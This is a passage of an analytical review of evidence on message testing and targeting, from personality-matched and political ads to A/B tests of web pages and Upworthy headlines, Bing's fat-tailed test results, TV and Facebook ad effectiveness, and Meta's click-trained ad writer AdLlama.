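| Crossword app | Mismatched ad | Clicks | 38% | 430 |
| Crossword app | Mismatched ad | Installs | 31% | 160 |
| Puzzle game | Standard ad | Clicks | 30% | 155 |
| Puzzle game | Standard ad | Installs | 20% | 60 |

The beauty campaign reached over three million people but produced only 390 purchases, so the 54% gain amounted to one extra purchase for every 19,000 people. That could still be worthwhile for a retailer, because matching the ads costs little.

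Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones also overstates the gain over showing everyone the same ad, because a single ad already matches about half of its audience. If matched ads do 54% better than mismatched ones, they do only about 21% better than a single ad for everyone, assuming equally good ads and equally large groups. If one of the ads is better overall, the gain over showing everyone that ad is even smaller.

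Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's algorithm determined which people in each audience saw which ad, and it is designed to show each ad to the people most likely to respond. Extraverts who saw the extravert ad may therefore have differed from extraverts who saw the introvert ad. If so, the better results could come from those differences rather than from matching the ads to personality. The same problem affects many comparisons on ad platforms.

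Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. To produce a false matching effect, it would have had to find better customers for the extravert ad among extraverts and for the introvert ad among introverts. Finding better customers for just one of the ads would have helped that ad in both audiences.

This makes a completely spurious result less likely, but the algorithm could still have exaggerated a small real effect. If a matched ad gets slightly more clicks at first, the algorithm has more data on who responds to it and can find more customers faster. The studies are decent evidence that personality matching can have some effect, though poor evidence of its size. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each person to an ad before the algorithm could influence who saw it.

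Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political ads matched to personality and showed that generative AI can automate the matching. Matching helped in all four studies, though they call the effects "rather small". They calculate that, out of every 100,000 people, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more, and moving from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

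These numbers would be enormous in an election, but they don't measure changed minds. Participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed on a five-point scale, and the calculation counts any rating above the midpoint as persuasion. People can find an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, and matching may mainly produce ads that people like. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalyzes what appear to be the same data and finds that ratings depended far more on the ad than on matching. A campaign with such ads would gain more by picking a good one than by matching a mediocre one to people's traits.

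Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether warnings protect people from targeted ads. In three studies, 666, 432 and 669 people saw ads that did or didn't match their personality, with or without a popup warning about targeting. They rated matched ads as more persuasive, and the warnings made no meaningful difference. This is discouraging for regulators who hope that labels will be enough. But the outcome was again a rating, and someone who takes a warning seriously might still rate an ad as persuasive while refusing to be persuaded by it.

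Much of the public fear of personality matching goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data on some 50 million people to target political ads in the 2016 US presidential election. No published experiment measured the effect of its ads, and MIT News notes that it remains unclear whether they worked. The studies above suggest that matching added little. If an ordinary ad close to a presidential election moves people by 0.2 percentage points, and matching makes it 21% more effective, the extra effect is about 0.04 percentage points, or 400 people in a million.

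### Why some studies find a gain

The studies differ in several ways that matter more than their headline results suggest.

| Study | Matched messages compared with | Outcome | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, immigration | Best single ad | Policy attitude | More than twice as persuasive |
| Tappin and colleagues, basic income | Best single ad | Policy attitude | No clear winner |
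| Hackenburg and Margetts | Untailored message | Policy attitude | 22% less persuasive, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Generic message | Policy attitude | No clear difference |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic posts | Donations | No clear gain, then 23% |
| Matz and colleagues | Mismatched or standard ads | Clicks, installs, purchases | 20–54% more |
| Simchon and colleagues | Less well-matched ads | Rated persuasiveness | Small gain |

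Studies that compare matched messages with mismatched ones tend to find gains, partly because mismatching can make a message less persuasive. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, tailored messages about NATO were nearly six times as persuasive as wrongly tailored ones, but a third less persuasive than the untailored message. Without the untailored message, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence for microtargeting.

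Ratings of persuasiveness are also an unreliable measure of actual persuasion. In the second charity experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale, even though the personalized posts raised more money overall. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments with the opposite pattern, in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on donations.

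The number of traits seems to matter least. Neither Tappin and colleagues nor Hackenburg and Margetts found that using more traits increased persuasion, and the most successful political example used only one. These findings fit poorly with the popular idea of microtargeting, in which a campaign persuades people by knowing a great deal about each of them.

### Retirement savings

Companies can learn which messages work on which people more easily than campaigns can. David Rand, one of Tappin's coauthors, points out in MIT News that a business can see whether a person bought its product and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

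Bösch, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing*, worked with a financial company that reminds its customers, most of them in Switzerland, how much more they can put into a retirement account tax-free that year. In 2021 they randomly assigned 22,919 customers to receive one of two reminders. The loss version warned them not to miss out on tax benefits and showed the unused amount in red. The gain version invited them to secure the benefits and showed the same amount in gray. They repeated the experiment in 2022 with 18,288 customers.

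The researchers used the 2021 data to train a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. Its inputs were 13 traits, including age, past payments and the skills each customer's job requires. The researchers then used the model to predict which reminder would suit each customer in the 2022 experiment.

They did not send customers the reminders that the model recommended. But because the company had assigned reminders at random in 2022, about half of the customers had received the recommended one anyway. The researchers used those customers' behavior to estimate what would have happened if everyone had. They compared several ways of choosing a reminder:

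| Rule for choosing the reminder | Estimated number who add savings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gain version for everyone | 753 | 4.12% |
| Loss version for everyone | 829 | 4.53% |
| By gender | 783 | 4.28% |
| By value of the customer's contract | 798 | 4.36% |
| By management skills | 817 | 4.47% |
| Conventional statistical model, 13 traits | 867 | 4.74% |
| Causal forest, 13 traits | 1,255 | 6.86% |

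The causal forest's estimated gain over the best single reminder is 51%. The researchers also estimate that matching would raise the average amount from €2,062 to €2,442 among those who add savings. This appears to be the best result for microtargeting so far, because it uses the fair comparison, measures real financial decisions, and tests the model on data from a different year. It also contradicts the pattern in political studies, because the gain depends on complicated combinations of many traits. The researchers' simple rules, based on earlier theories about who responds to losses, all did worse than sending everyone the loss version.

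But the 51% is hard to believe. The causal forest assigned the gain version to 8,378 customers. Bösch and colleagues estimate that 5.09% of them would add savings after seeing it, and that the loss version would lower this share by 5.01 percentage points, to about 0.1%, or seven people. A red bar and a few different words would have to stop nearly everyone in this group who would otherwise have saved. Changes in wording almost never have such a large effect, so there may be a problem with the estimates.

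The conventional model, which used the same 13 traits, gives another reason for doubt. It showed no significant evidence that customers differed in their response to the two reminders (P = 0.66), and its estimated gain was only about 5%. Bösch and colleagues argue that it missed nonlinear patterns, such as a response to the loss version that rises with age until 50 and then drops sharply. That could be true, but outsiders can't check it because customer privacy prevents the researchers from sharing the data. They made their code public but didn't preregister the experiments.

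The company could settle the question with its next annual reminder by randomly choosing some customers to get the causal forest's recommendation and others to get the loss version. If the gain is 51%, about 3,100 customers would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is closer to the conventional model's 5%, the company would need more than 300,000.

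## A/B tests of web pages and headlines

An A/B test is a message test on a website's own visitors, so the site doesn't have to recruit or pay participants. The site randomly shows each visitor one of two or more versions of a page, headline or button, then counts how many people in each group click, sign up or buy. Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

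A click is much easier to get than a vote or a vaccination. It mostly shows that something caught a person's attention, and they may then disagree with the article or forget it. A/B tests are therefore good evidence about how much testers can gain by trying many versions, but weak evidence about how much they can change beliefs.

### The Obama sign-up page

Siroker (2010), in *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment*, describes a test he ran in December 2007 as director of analytics for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. The campaign wanted more visitors to its website to leave their email addresses. It tested all 24 combinations of four sign-up buttons with three images and three videos on 310,382 visitors, about 13,000 per combination. This design needs fewer visitors than separate tests because each visitor helps test both a button and an image or video. About 78,000 people saw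 each button, and about 52,000 saw each image or video.

The original page signed up 8.26% of its visitors. The winner, which had a family photo and a "Learn More" button, signed up 11.6%, a relative improvement of 40.6%. Every video, including the one the staff had favored, did worse than every image.

Luck explains little of this gain. With 13,000 visitors per version, each sign-up rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If all 24 versions had been equally good, the top one would have beaten the mean by only about half a point on average, but the actual winner beat the original by 3.3 points.

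The claimed effect on donations is much less certain. About 10 million people signed up through the page during the campaign. Siroker assumes the improvement lasted throughout, in which case 2.88 million of them would not have signed up on the original page. Subscribers gave an average of $21 each, so he credits the test with an extra $60 million. A later book chapter, *How A/B Testing Helped Win the White House—Twice*, gives $57 million.

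This projection assumes that the extra subscribers gave as much as average ones. Committed supporters would probably have signed up regardless of the page, so people who signed up because of a better photo were presumably less eager to give. Some of them might also have signed up on a later visit, or donated without joining the list. If a third would have joined anyway and the rest gave a quarter of the average, the test raised about $10 million, which would still be an excellent return on one test.

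The campaign could have checked by comparing later donations from the visitors who saw each version, but Siroker reports no such comparison. He later helped create Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, and his account ends by recommending it.

### How many winners are real

Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of A/B tests at large companies, write that improvements are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. At Airbnb, 250 tests over a year and a half together raised the share of users who booked by 6%.

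In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimate that about 70% of the changes had no true effect, so 18–25% of the results that were statistically significant at the 5% level were false positives, as were 28–37% of those significant at the 10% level.

For example, out of 1,000 tests, 700 would have no true effect, and 5% of those, or 35, would look significant by chance. If 140 of the 300 real effects also reached significance, 35 of the 175 significant results would be false, or 20%. Even if larger samples let the tests detect all 300 real effects, about 10% of the significant results would still be false.

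Many testers increase the risk of a false discovery by stopping a test as soon as the result looks good. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Each extra look at the data makes it more likely that a version will appear to win by chance. Among the experiments stopped this way, early stopping raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. Adopting a useless version does little direct harm, but the site may then stop looking for a better one. Berman and colleagues estimate that the site misses an average improvement of 1.95% as a result.

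Small samples can also make tiny effects look large. A 2023 marketing article reported that changing square buttons to rounded ones increased clicks by 55%, in a test with only 919 visits. At that sample size, only a difference of around 50% or more could reach statistical significance. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with 1.9 to 2.9 million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

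### Upworthy's headlines

The largest public collection of message tests comes from Upworthy, an American website that became famous for headlines designed to attract clicks. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, an early Upworthy video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" attracted 17 million views after the site renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) makes public the 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 combinations of headlines and images, which Upworthy displayed 538 million times. Editors watched the results come in and decided when to stop each test, without calculating beforehand how many readers they needed. They usually published the winning combination but sometimes chose another.

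Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) later warned in *Author Correction* that up to 7,004 of these tests, or 22%, were probably not properly randomized. A storage system that handled heavy traffic seems to have served one version at a time. They advise researchers to exclude all tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014.

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, identified 17,681 tests in the archive that compared headlines, usually four or five per article. These tests used 277 million displays. The same number of survey responses would have cost about $200 million at the 75 cents per response that Tappin and Hewitt assume for health surveys.

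But each headline got only about 48 clicks on average, so luck played a large part in which ones won. In one test, a headline that presented Yoko Ono as the last obstacle to fracking in New York had more than twice the click rate of "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply", based on only 34 clicks against 15. The Yoko Ono headline's click rate was nearly 50% above the average of the three headlines in the test, and part of that lead was probably luck.

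The typical true gap is smaller. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, examined 4,305 of the later tests and found that 67% contained at least one pair of headlines with significantly different click rates. If all headlines were equally good, about 20% of tests with four headlines would contain such a pair by chance. We would expect a figure of roughly 67% if the true click rates within a test had a spread of 20% of their average.

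On that estimate, the best of four headlines is about 21% better than average, and the winner of a typical Upworthy test is about 17% better. With an average click rate of 1.35%, the winner gets about two extra clicks per 1,000 times it is shown. The spread is only about 0.02 SDs, in the same range as the differences between election ads. Upworthy could profit from such small differences because millions of people saw its headlines.

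Researchers have used the archive to study which wording attracts clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* links clicks to negative language, and *Reading dies in complexity* finds that readers prefer simple writing. Jung and An cite a 2026 analysis in which numerals raised click rates by 5.2%. They also found that headlines with question marks tended to lose. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for a headline that asked why nobody calls Batman crazy.

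An A/B test measures how well a headline does on the day of the test, so these patterns may not last once competitors and platforms react. Many publishers copied Upworthy's style, and by 2015 one of its founders was apologizing for having broken the internet. In 2016, Facebook changed its algorithm to show fewer such headlines.

### Language models as testers and writers

People are bad at guessing which headlines will get more clicks. Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates, and the respondents did not do significantly better than chance at picking the one with the higher rate. When they asked GPT-4 to pick the best headline in each test, it was right about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

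Current models are better at predicting which headline will win. Jung and An gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in clicks from each of 2,892 tests, and it picked the winner 72.1% of the time. A far smaller model they had trained on Upworthy's click records reached 86.5%. Opus 5.5 underestimated how much question marks reduce clicks, and the small model favored questions before that training.

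If Opus 5.5 had judged 72% of all pairs correctly, its judgments would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the true click rates. The real correlation is probably lower, because the 72% comes from clearly separated pairs, which are easier to judge. Given the spread estimated above, Upworthy's own tests had a reliability of about 0.8. A site could therefore use a model to discard weak headlines without testing them on readers, but would still gain by testing the rest.

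Ye and colleagues combined prediction with testing. Their system starts with a trained model's predictions and then, while the test is still running, shifts readers towards the headlines that are doing best. Fewer readers see bad headlines, which matters because news goes stale within a day or two. In simulations based on Upworthy's data, the system got 4–9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test.

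Models can also write the candidate headlines. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) uses a model to write Upworthy-style headlines for an article, each following one of four strategies, such as stirring emotion or withholding a key detail. Each strategy has a generic and a tailored form, which gives eight kinds of headline per article at almost no cost. The instructions prohibit inventing facts, but a test that counts only clicks wouldn't show whether the headlines contain invented facts.

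### A few ideas that supply most of the gain

Versions that cost almost nothing to produce are worth most if a few of them are far better than the rest. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in 1,466 tests at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. They reported it in *A/B Testing*, a draft of their 2020 paper *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*. Their main outcome was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted.

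The average change in the success rate was 0.001%, and the middle half of the results spanned 0.036%. But the best result was a gain of 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen if effects followed a bell curve. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper, in which the top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of Bing's historical gains. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that adopting every idea without testing would have made Bing slightly worse, so all its progress had to come from choosing which ideas to adopt.

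Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The chance that an idea's effect exceeds a large value x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that α is 1.15 for the success rate, so ideas that are twice as good are only about 2.2 times rarer. If α were 4, they would be 16 times rarer.

Azevedo and colleagues show that the best way to test depends on whether α is above or below 3. A small test on n people can only find ideas whose effects are several standard errors above zero, and the standard error shrinks in proportion to √n. Adding up the gains from all the ideas above that cutoff gives a total value proportional to

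n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so doubling the sample less than doubles the value of the test, and the site gains more by using the extra people to test another idea. If α is above 3, the exponent is above 1, and the site gains more by running fewer, larger tests.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a site that signs up 10% of its visitors has 900,000 visitors for testing. It can test ten ideas on 90,000 people each or a hundred ideas on 9,000 each, and it will adopt the idea with the best result. In the first row of the table, the ideas' effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.01 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.1. In the second row, one idea in a hundred adds one percentage point and the others do nothing, which gives the same mean and almost the same standard deviation.

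| Kind of effects | Average true gain, ten large tests | Average true gain, a hundred small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.12 points | 0.09 points |
| Rare big winners | 0.10 points | about 0.5 points |

If the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, the small tests are too noisy to tell good ideas from slightly worse ones. When winners are rare, the main difficulty is having one among the candidates. Ten ideas include a winner less than 10% of the time, and a hundred include one 63% of the time. Even a small test will usually detect one, because a gain of one point is about three standard errors.

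For Bing, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 20% more ideas, with proportionally smaller samples, would increase the total gain by 18.49%.

Fat tails also change how a site should correct for luck. When effects follow a bell curve, the analyst shrinks every result by the same proportion. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* that with fat tails, modest winners are probably lucky and should shrink almost to zero, while extreme results should shrink very little. They cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay too.

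Software errors can make the tails of the distribution of test results look fatter than they are, because a broken test can produce an extreme result. In one Wikimedia Foundation test, rounded corners on a donation box seemed to reduce donations by 15%, but a bug had unbalanced the groups. Azevedo and colleagues removed tests with signs of such problems. They also warn against extrapolating from Bing to newer products or completely different settings.

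### Whether political messages have rare winners

Bing's data give a reason to doubt that persuasion works like clicks. The four short-run outcomes all had α below 1.4, but two measures of users' long-run engagement had α of about 4, which favors large tests. Votes are more like long-run engagement than like a successful search. However, the long-run measures were too noisy for the tests to reveal much about their true tails.

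Politics probably has both patterns. Sign-up pages and fundraising emails seem closer to the first, because a confusing button or slow video can stop many willing people, and removing that obstacle brings a large gain. Changing votes seems closer to the second, because voters weigh a message against everything they already know, and no single obstacle is likely to account for most of their resistance.

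The effects of election ads vary less than those of the ideas Bing tested. If 2% of the ads had supplied three quarters of the total persuasion, the spread of effects would have been about five times the average effect. Hewitt and colleagues found a spread of about half the average.

But a few ads could be exceptional even if the spread is small. The 2020 presidential ads had an average effect of 0.85 points and a spread of 0.34. Effects that follow a bell curve could have that spread, but so could a set in which one ad in 50 moves people by 3.2 points and the rest by 0.8.

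A campaign that tested a hundred ads on 717 people each, with the residual SD of 15 points assumed earlier, would gain about 50% in the survey if effects followed a bell curve, and more than 200% if there were rare winners. The selection gains calculated so far for election ads all assume a bell curve, so they could be much too low when a campaign tests very many ads.

Retesting the top ads on new people would show which pattern is right. If the ads' effects follow a bell curve, the winner of a test with 717 people per ad should keep only about a quarter of its apparent lead. If instead a few ads are much better than the rest, those few should keep nearly all of their lead. Azevedo and colleagues describe a way to check this with existing data, by randomly splitting each test's respondents in half and seeing how well the results in one half predict those in the other. Hewitt and colleagues'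 public data may be enough to try it.

A rare, highly effective ad might also come from the strange ideas that consultants never film, and language models could now supply thousands of these for testing. But if the models mostly write variations on familiar arguments, the extra candidates would do little to improve the chance of finding one.

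## Facebook and television ads: sales effects and machine-written copy

Companies want clicks mainly because they hope clicks will lead to sales. As in elections, the value of choosing a better ad depends on how much an average ad achieves, which is usually very little for established brands on television.

### Television ads for 288 brands

In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) combined store sales with television advertising data for 288 large US brands of packaged goods. For each brand they estimated the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which current and future sales rise when the brand advertises 1% more. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubles its advertising sells about 1% more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

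Shapiro and colleagues used observational data. Brands advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, which makes ads look more effective than they are. To correct for this, the study relied on the fact that stations sell most airtime in bulk and far in advance, so the amount a brand gets in a particular city and week is partly accidental. Adjusting for differences between stores, seasons and months, to isolate this accidental part, cut the median elasticity from 0.030 to 0.014. Comparing stores on either side of the borders between television markets gave nearly the same estimate.

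Meta-analyses of earlier studies had found average elasticities above 0.15. At an elasticity of 0.15, doubling a brand's advertising raises sales by 11%. Publication bias may explain part of the gap. Experiments from the 1980s that randomly varied the ads households received are harder to dismiss, and they found an average elasticity of 0.05.

Such small effects seldom cover the cost of the ads. If the manufacturer earns 30 cents on each dollar of retail sales, the median brand got back about 12 cents for every dollar it spent on a typical week of ads. More than 80% of brands lost money on such a week, and only about a third made more money with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with no television ads. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that brands may keep running unprofitable ads because managers fear for their jobs if they reveal the losses, or because managers believe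 inflated estimates of the ads' effects.

Among brands whose ads seemed to have a positive effect, the median brand would need ads 5.4 times as effective for a typical week to break even. If consumer ads vary as much as election ads, with a relative spread of 0.5, even the best of a hundred ads would be only about 2.3 times as effective as the average one. However, the study measured the amount of advertising, not the differences between ads, so it can't rule out that a few unusually good ads are very profitable.

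### 663 experiments on Facebook

Facebook lets advertisers measure their campaigns with lift tests, randomized experiments in which a control group can't see the campaign's ads. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analyzed 663 lift tests chosen to represent the large ones that US advertisers ran between November 2019 and March 2020. The median test included 7.3 million people and ran for 30 days.

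To see what an advertiser would have concluded without a control group, they also ignored theirs and compared people who saw the ads with people who could have seen them but didn't. They used deep learning and more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for differences between these people, and tried two methods. One matched people who were equally likely to see the ads. The other, double machine learning, also predicted how likely each person was to buy. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ads raised an outcome among the people who saw them.

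| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views and other early steps | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a cart and other middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases, sign-ups and app launches | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's estimate of the typical effect on purchases and sign-ups was almost five times the true effect. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), an earlier analysis of 15 Facebook experiments, found that in half of them every non-experimental method's estimate of the effect on purchases was off by a factor of three.

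These methods fail because Facebook tries to show ads to people who are likely to respond, and it doesn't keep all the data it used to choose them. Even a slight preference for likely buyers can distort the results by more than the ad's actual effect. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 per sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If 1% of people who don't see the ad buy the product, and Facebook shows the ad to people who are a tenth more likely to buy, then 1.1% of viewers would have bought the product anyway. Even if the ad had no effect, comparing the two groups would suggest that it produced one extra sale per 1,000 viewers, six times what it needs to break even.

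The true effects are also small in absolute terms. The median campaign produced two extra purchases, sign-ups or app launches per 10,000 people who saw the ads. Averaged over everyone the campaign could have reached, the median effect was 0.0036 SDs, close to the 0.004 SDs (0.2 points) assumed earlier for a political ad in actual use. These advertisers had chosen to run experiments, so their results may not be typical of Facebook advertisers.

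### Why sales rarely show which ad is better

An experiment removes the bias, but purchases vary so much between people that the result is often still uninformative. Lewis and Rao's *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) covers 25 experiments in which US retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on online ads. Most reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide.

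Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person and lasted about two weeks, during which the average customer spent $7. Most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. Suppose the retailer keeps half of its revenue as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, which would be excellent for two weeks, the ads would have to bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, or 35 cents of sales.

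With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference in average sales is $75 × √(2/n):

- With 100,000 people per group, it is 34 cents, about as large as the effect itself. The experiment would usually fail to show that the ads did anything.
- With a million people per group, it is 11 cents, and the effect of 35 cents would stand out clearly.

But the retailer also wants to know whether the ads made money. They break even at 28 cents of sales, so the trial has to distinguish 35 cents from 28. By coincidence, comparing this ad with one that is 20% more effective means detecting the same seven-cent difference. A fifth of the effect requires 25 times as many people. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

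| What the trial has to show | Difference in sales per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The ads increase sales | $0.35 | 1.4 million |
| The ads return 25% instead of breaking even | $0.07 | 36 million |
| One ad is 20% better than another | $0.07 | 36 million |

Lewis and Rao calculate that the median retail experiment would need 61 times as many people to reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The median campaign in the study cost $75,000, while showing ads to 36 million people would cost about $5 million.

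A retailer can still benefit from a test that is unlikely to give a statistically significant result. If the retailer shows each of the two ads to a million people, the test has only about a 10% chance of a significant result, but the better ad will have higher sales about 75% of the time. With 100,000 people per ad, this falls to 58%, only slightly better than chance.

Differences in clicks are far easier to detect than differences in sales. If about 3% of views lead to a click, an advertiser needs about 25,000 views to detect a 20% difference in clicks between two ads, roughly 1,500 times fewer than it needs for sales. This gives advertisers a strong practical reason to choose ads by clicks, even when they care only about sales.

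### When the platform chooses the audience

Comparing clicks on two ads can mislead because, although the platform's A/B testing tool splits users at random between them, its algorithm then decides which users in each half see the ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that the two ads therefore reach different mixes of people, and that the advertiser can't detect this. They call this divergent delivery and demonstrate it in a test they ran on a major platform. The same problem makes it hard to trust the size of the gains from ads matched to personality.

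The press release for their study, Stone's *Market Researchers and Online Advertisers, Are A-B Tests Leading You Astray?*, uses the example of a landscaping company that specializes in native plants and saving water. Suppose that the company tests one ad about saving water and another about beautiful gardens, and that half of its potential customers are keen environmentalists. These are invented click-through rates:

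| Ad | Environmentalists | Everyone else | Shown to an even mix | Shown by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving water | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.25% | 3.3% |
| Beautiful gardens | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The garden ad does better with both environmentalists and other people, and would win a fair test by a third. But the water ad gets hardly any clicks from people who aren't environmentalists, so the algorithm learns to show it mostly to environmentalists, who make up 80% of its viewers in this example. The garden ad appeals more widely, so its viewers are an even mix of the two groups. The water ad therefore wins the platform's test by 10%, and a larger test would only make the company more confident in this result.

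The company may still be right to run the water ad on that platform, since the algorithm will probably keep showing it to environmentalists. But it would be wrong to put the ad on a billboard or to conclude that customers care more about water than about beauty. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz object less to the tests than to people presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments.

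Lift tests don't have this problem when they measure whether a campaign works, because an analyst can compare everyone who was allowed to see the ads with everyone in the control group, whether or not the algorithm picked them.

### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta has used its click data to train a language model to write ads. Its Text Generation tool takes an advertiser's text and suggests new versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of an ad at once. Meta trained the first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, to imitate good rewrites of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to write text that gets clicks.

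They began with old ads for which advertisers had written several texts by hand and kept everything else the same, including the image and the target audience. This gave them about seven million pairs of texts, each text with at least 2,000 views, in which one had a higher click-through rate than the other. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which scores any ad text with a number meant to reflect how well it attracts clicks. They then used reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model, scoring the texts it generated with the reward model and gradually adjusting it to produce texts that score higher.

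When trained for too long, the model began to write irrelevant or repetitive text that the reward model still scored highly. Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped the training early, using a second reward model and a small number of human judgments to choose the stopping point.

A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to an ad-writing tool that used either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. It covered about 640,000 ad versions. AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per 1,000 views. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

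Some of this gain may come from having more versions to choose from. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, but not more ads, and Meta's system shows the best-performing versions more often. If a typical ad went from three versions to about three and a half, and the versions differed as much as Upworthy's headlines did, the wider choice alone could have raised clicks by up to about 2%.

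The reward model was surprisingly weak. Given two new texts, it picked the one with more clicks only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the formula used earlier for agreement between two measures, that accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.22 between the model's scores and the measured click rates. Using the model to pick the best of ten drafts would raise clicks by about 7% if the drafts had a relative spread of 0.2, like Upworthy's headlines. So the training achieved roughly what Meta might have got by writing ten drafts for every ad and keeping the highest-scoring one. If the correlation were 0.6, picking from ten drafts this way would raise clicks by about 18%.

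Noise in the click data partly explains the low accuracy. Divergent delivery, where ads are shown to different kinds of people, may also have contributed, because the old ads went through a Meta feature that automatically gives more views to the texts that do best. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the text, but some of it may come from differences in who saw each text. This is less of a problem for the trial, which randomized advertisers and measured their results from the new text and Facebook's algorithm together.

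The trial didn't compare AdLlama with human writers working alone, so it can't show whether machine-written ads beat human ones. It also can't show what would happen if every advertiser used the model, because ads in the two groups competed for the same users' attention. Some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have come from users who would otherwise have clicked other ads.

All the researchers worked for Meta, which sells the ads and benefits if advertisers believe they work. But the result probably understates what a company could do now, because AdLlama was a small model built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and it learned from a single batch of old, human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues say they could improve it by repeatedly training it on the results of its own ads.

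### From clicks to purchases

Jiang and colleagues measured AdLlama's effect on clicks rather than sales because purchases are too rare and noisy, a difficulty Lewis and Rao also describe. If the extra people who clicked were as likely to buy as the others who clicked, sales from the ads would also rise by 6.7%. They may well be less likely to buy, since a small change in wording was enough to change whether they clicked.

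Suppose that 1,000 people would buy a product without any ads, and that a campaign with the 5% lift typical of the Facebook experiments raises this to 1,050. If AdLlama increases the campaign's effect on sales by the same percentage as it increases clicks, about three more people would buy the product. This could still be worth a lot to an advertiser with millions of customers, because the better text costs almost nothing.

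Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, studied 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms and found that clicks are a poor guide to how much a campaign sells. Advertisers often use last-click counts, which credit an ad with a purchase if the buyer clicked on it in the week before buying. These counts explained only 19% of the variation in how many extra purchases and other desired actions the campaigns caused per dollar. A statistical model trained on the results of other experiments explained 88%, using last-click counts and many other facts about each campaign.

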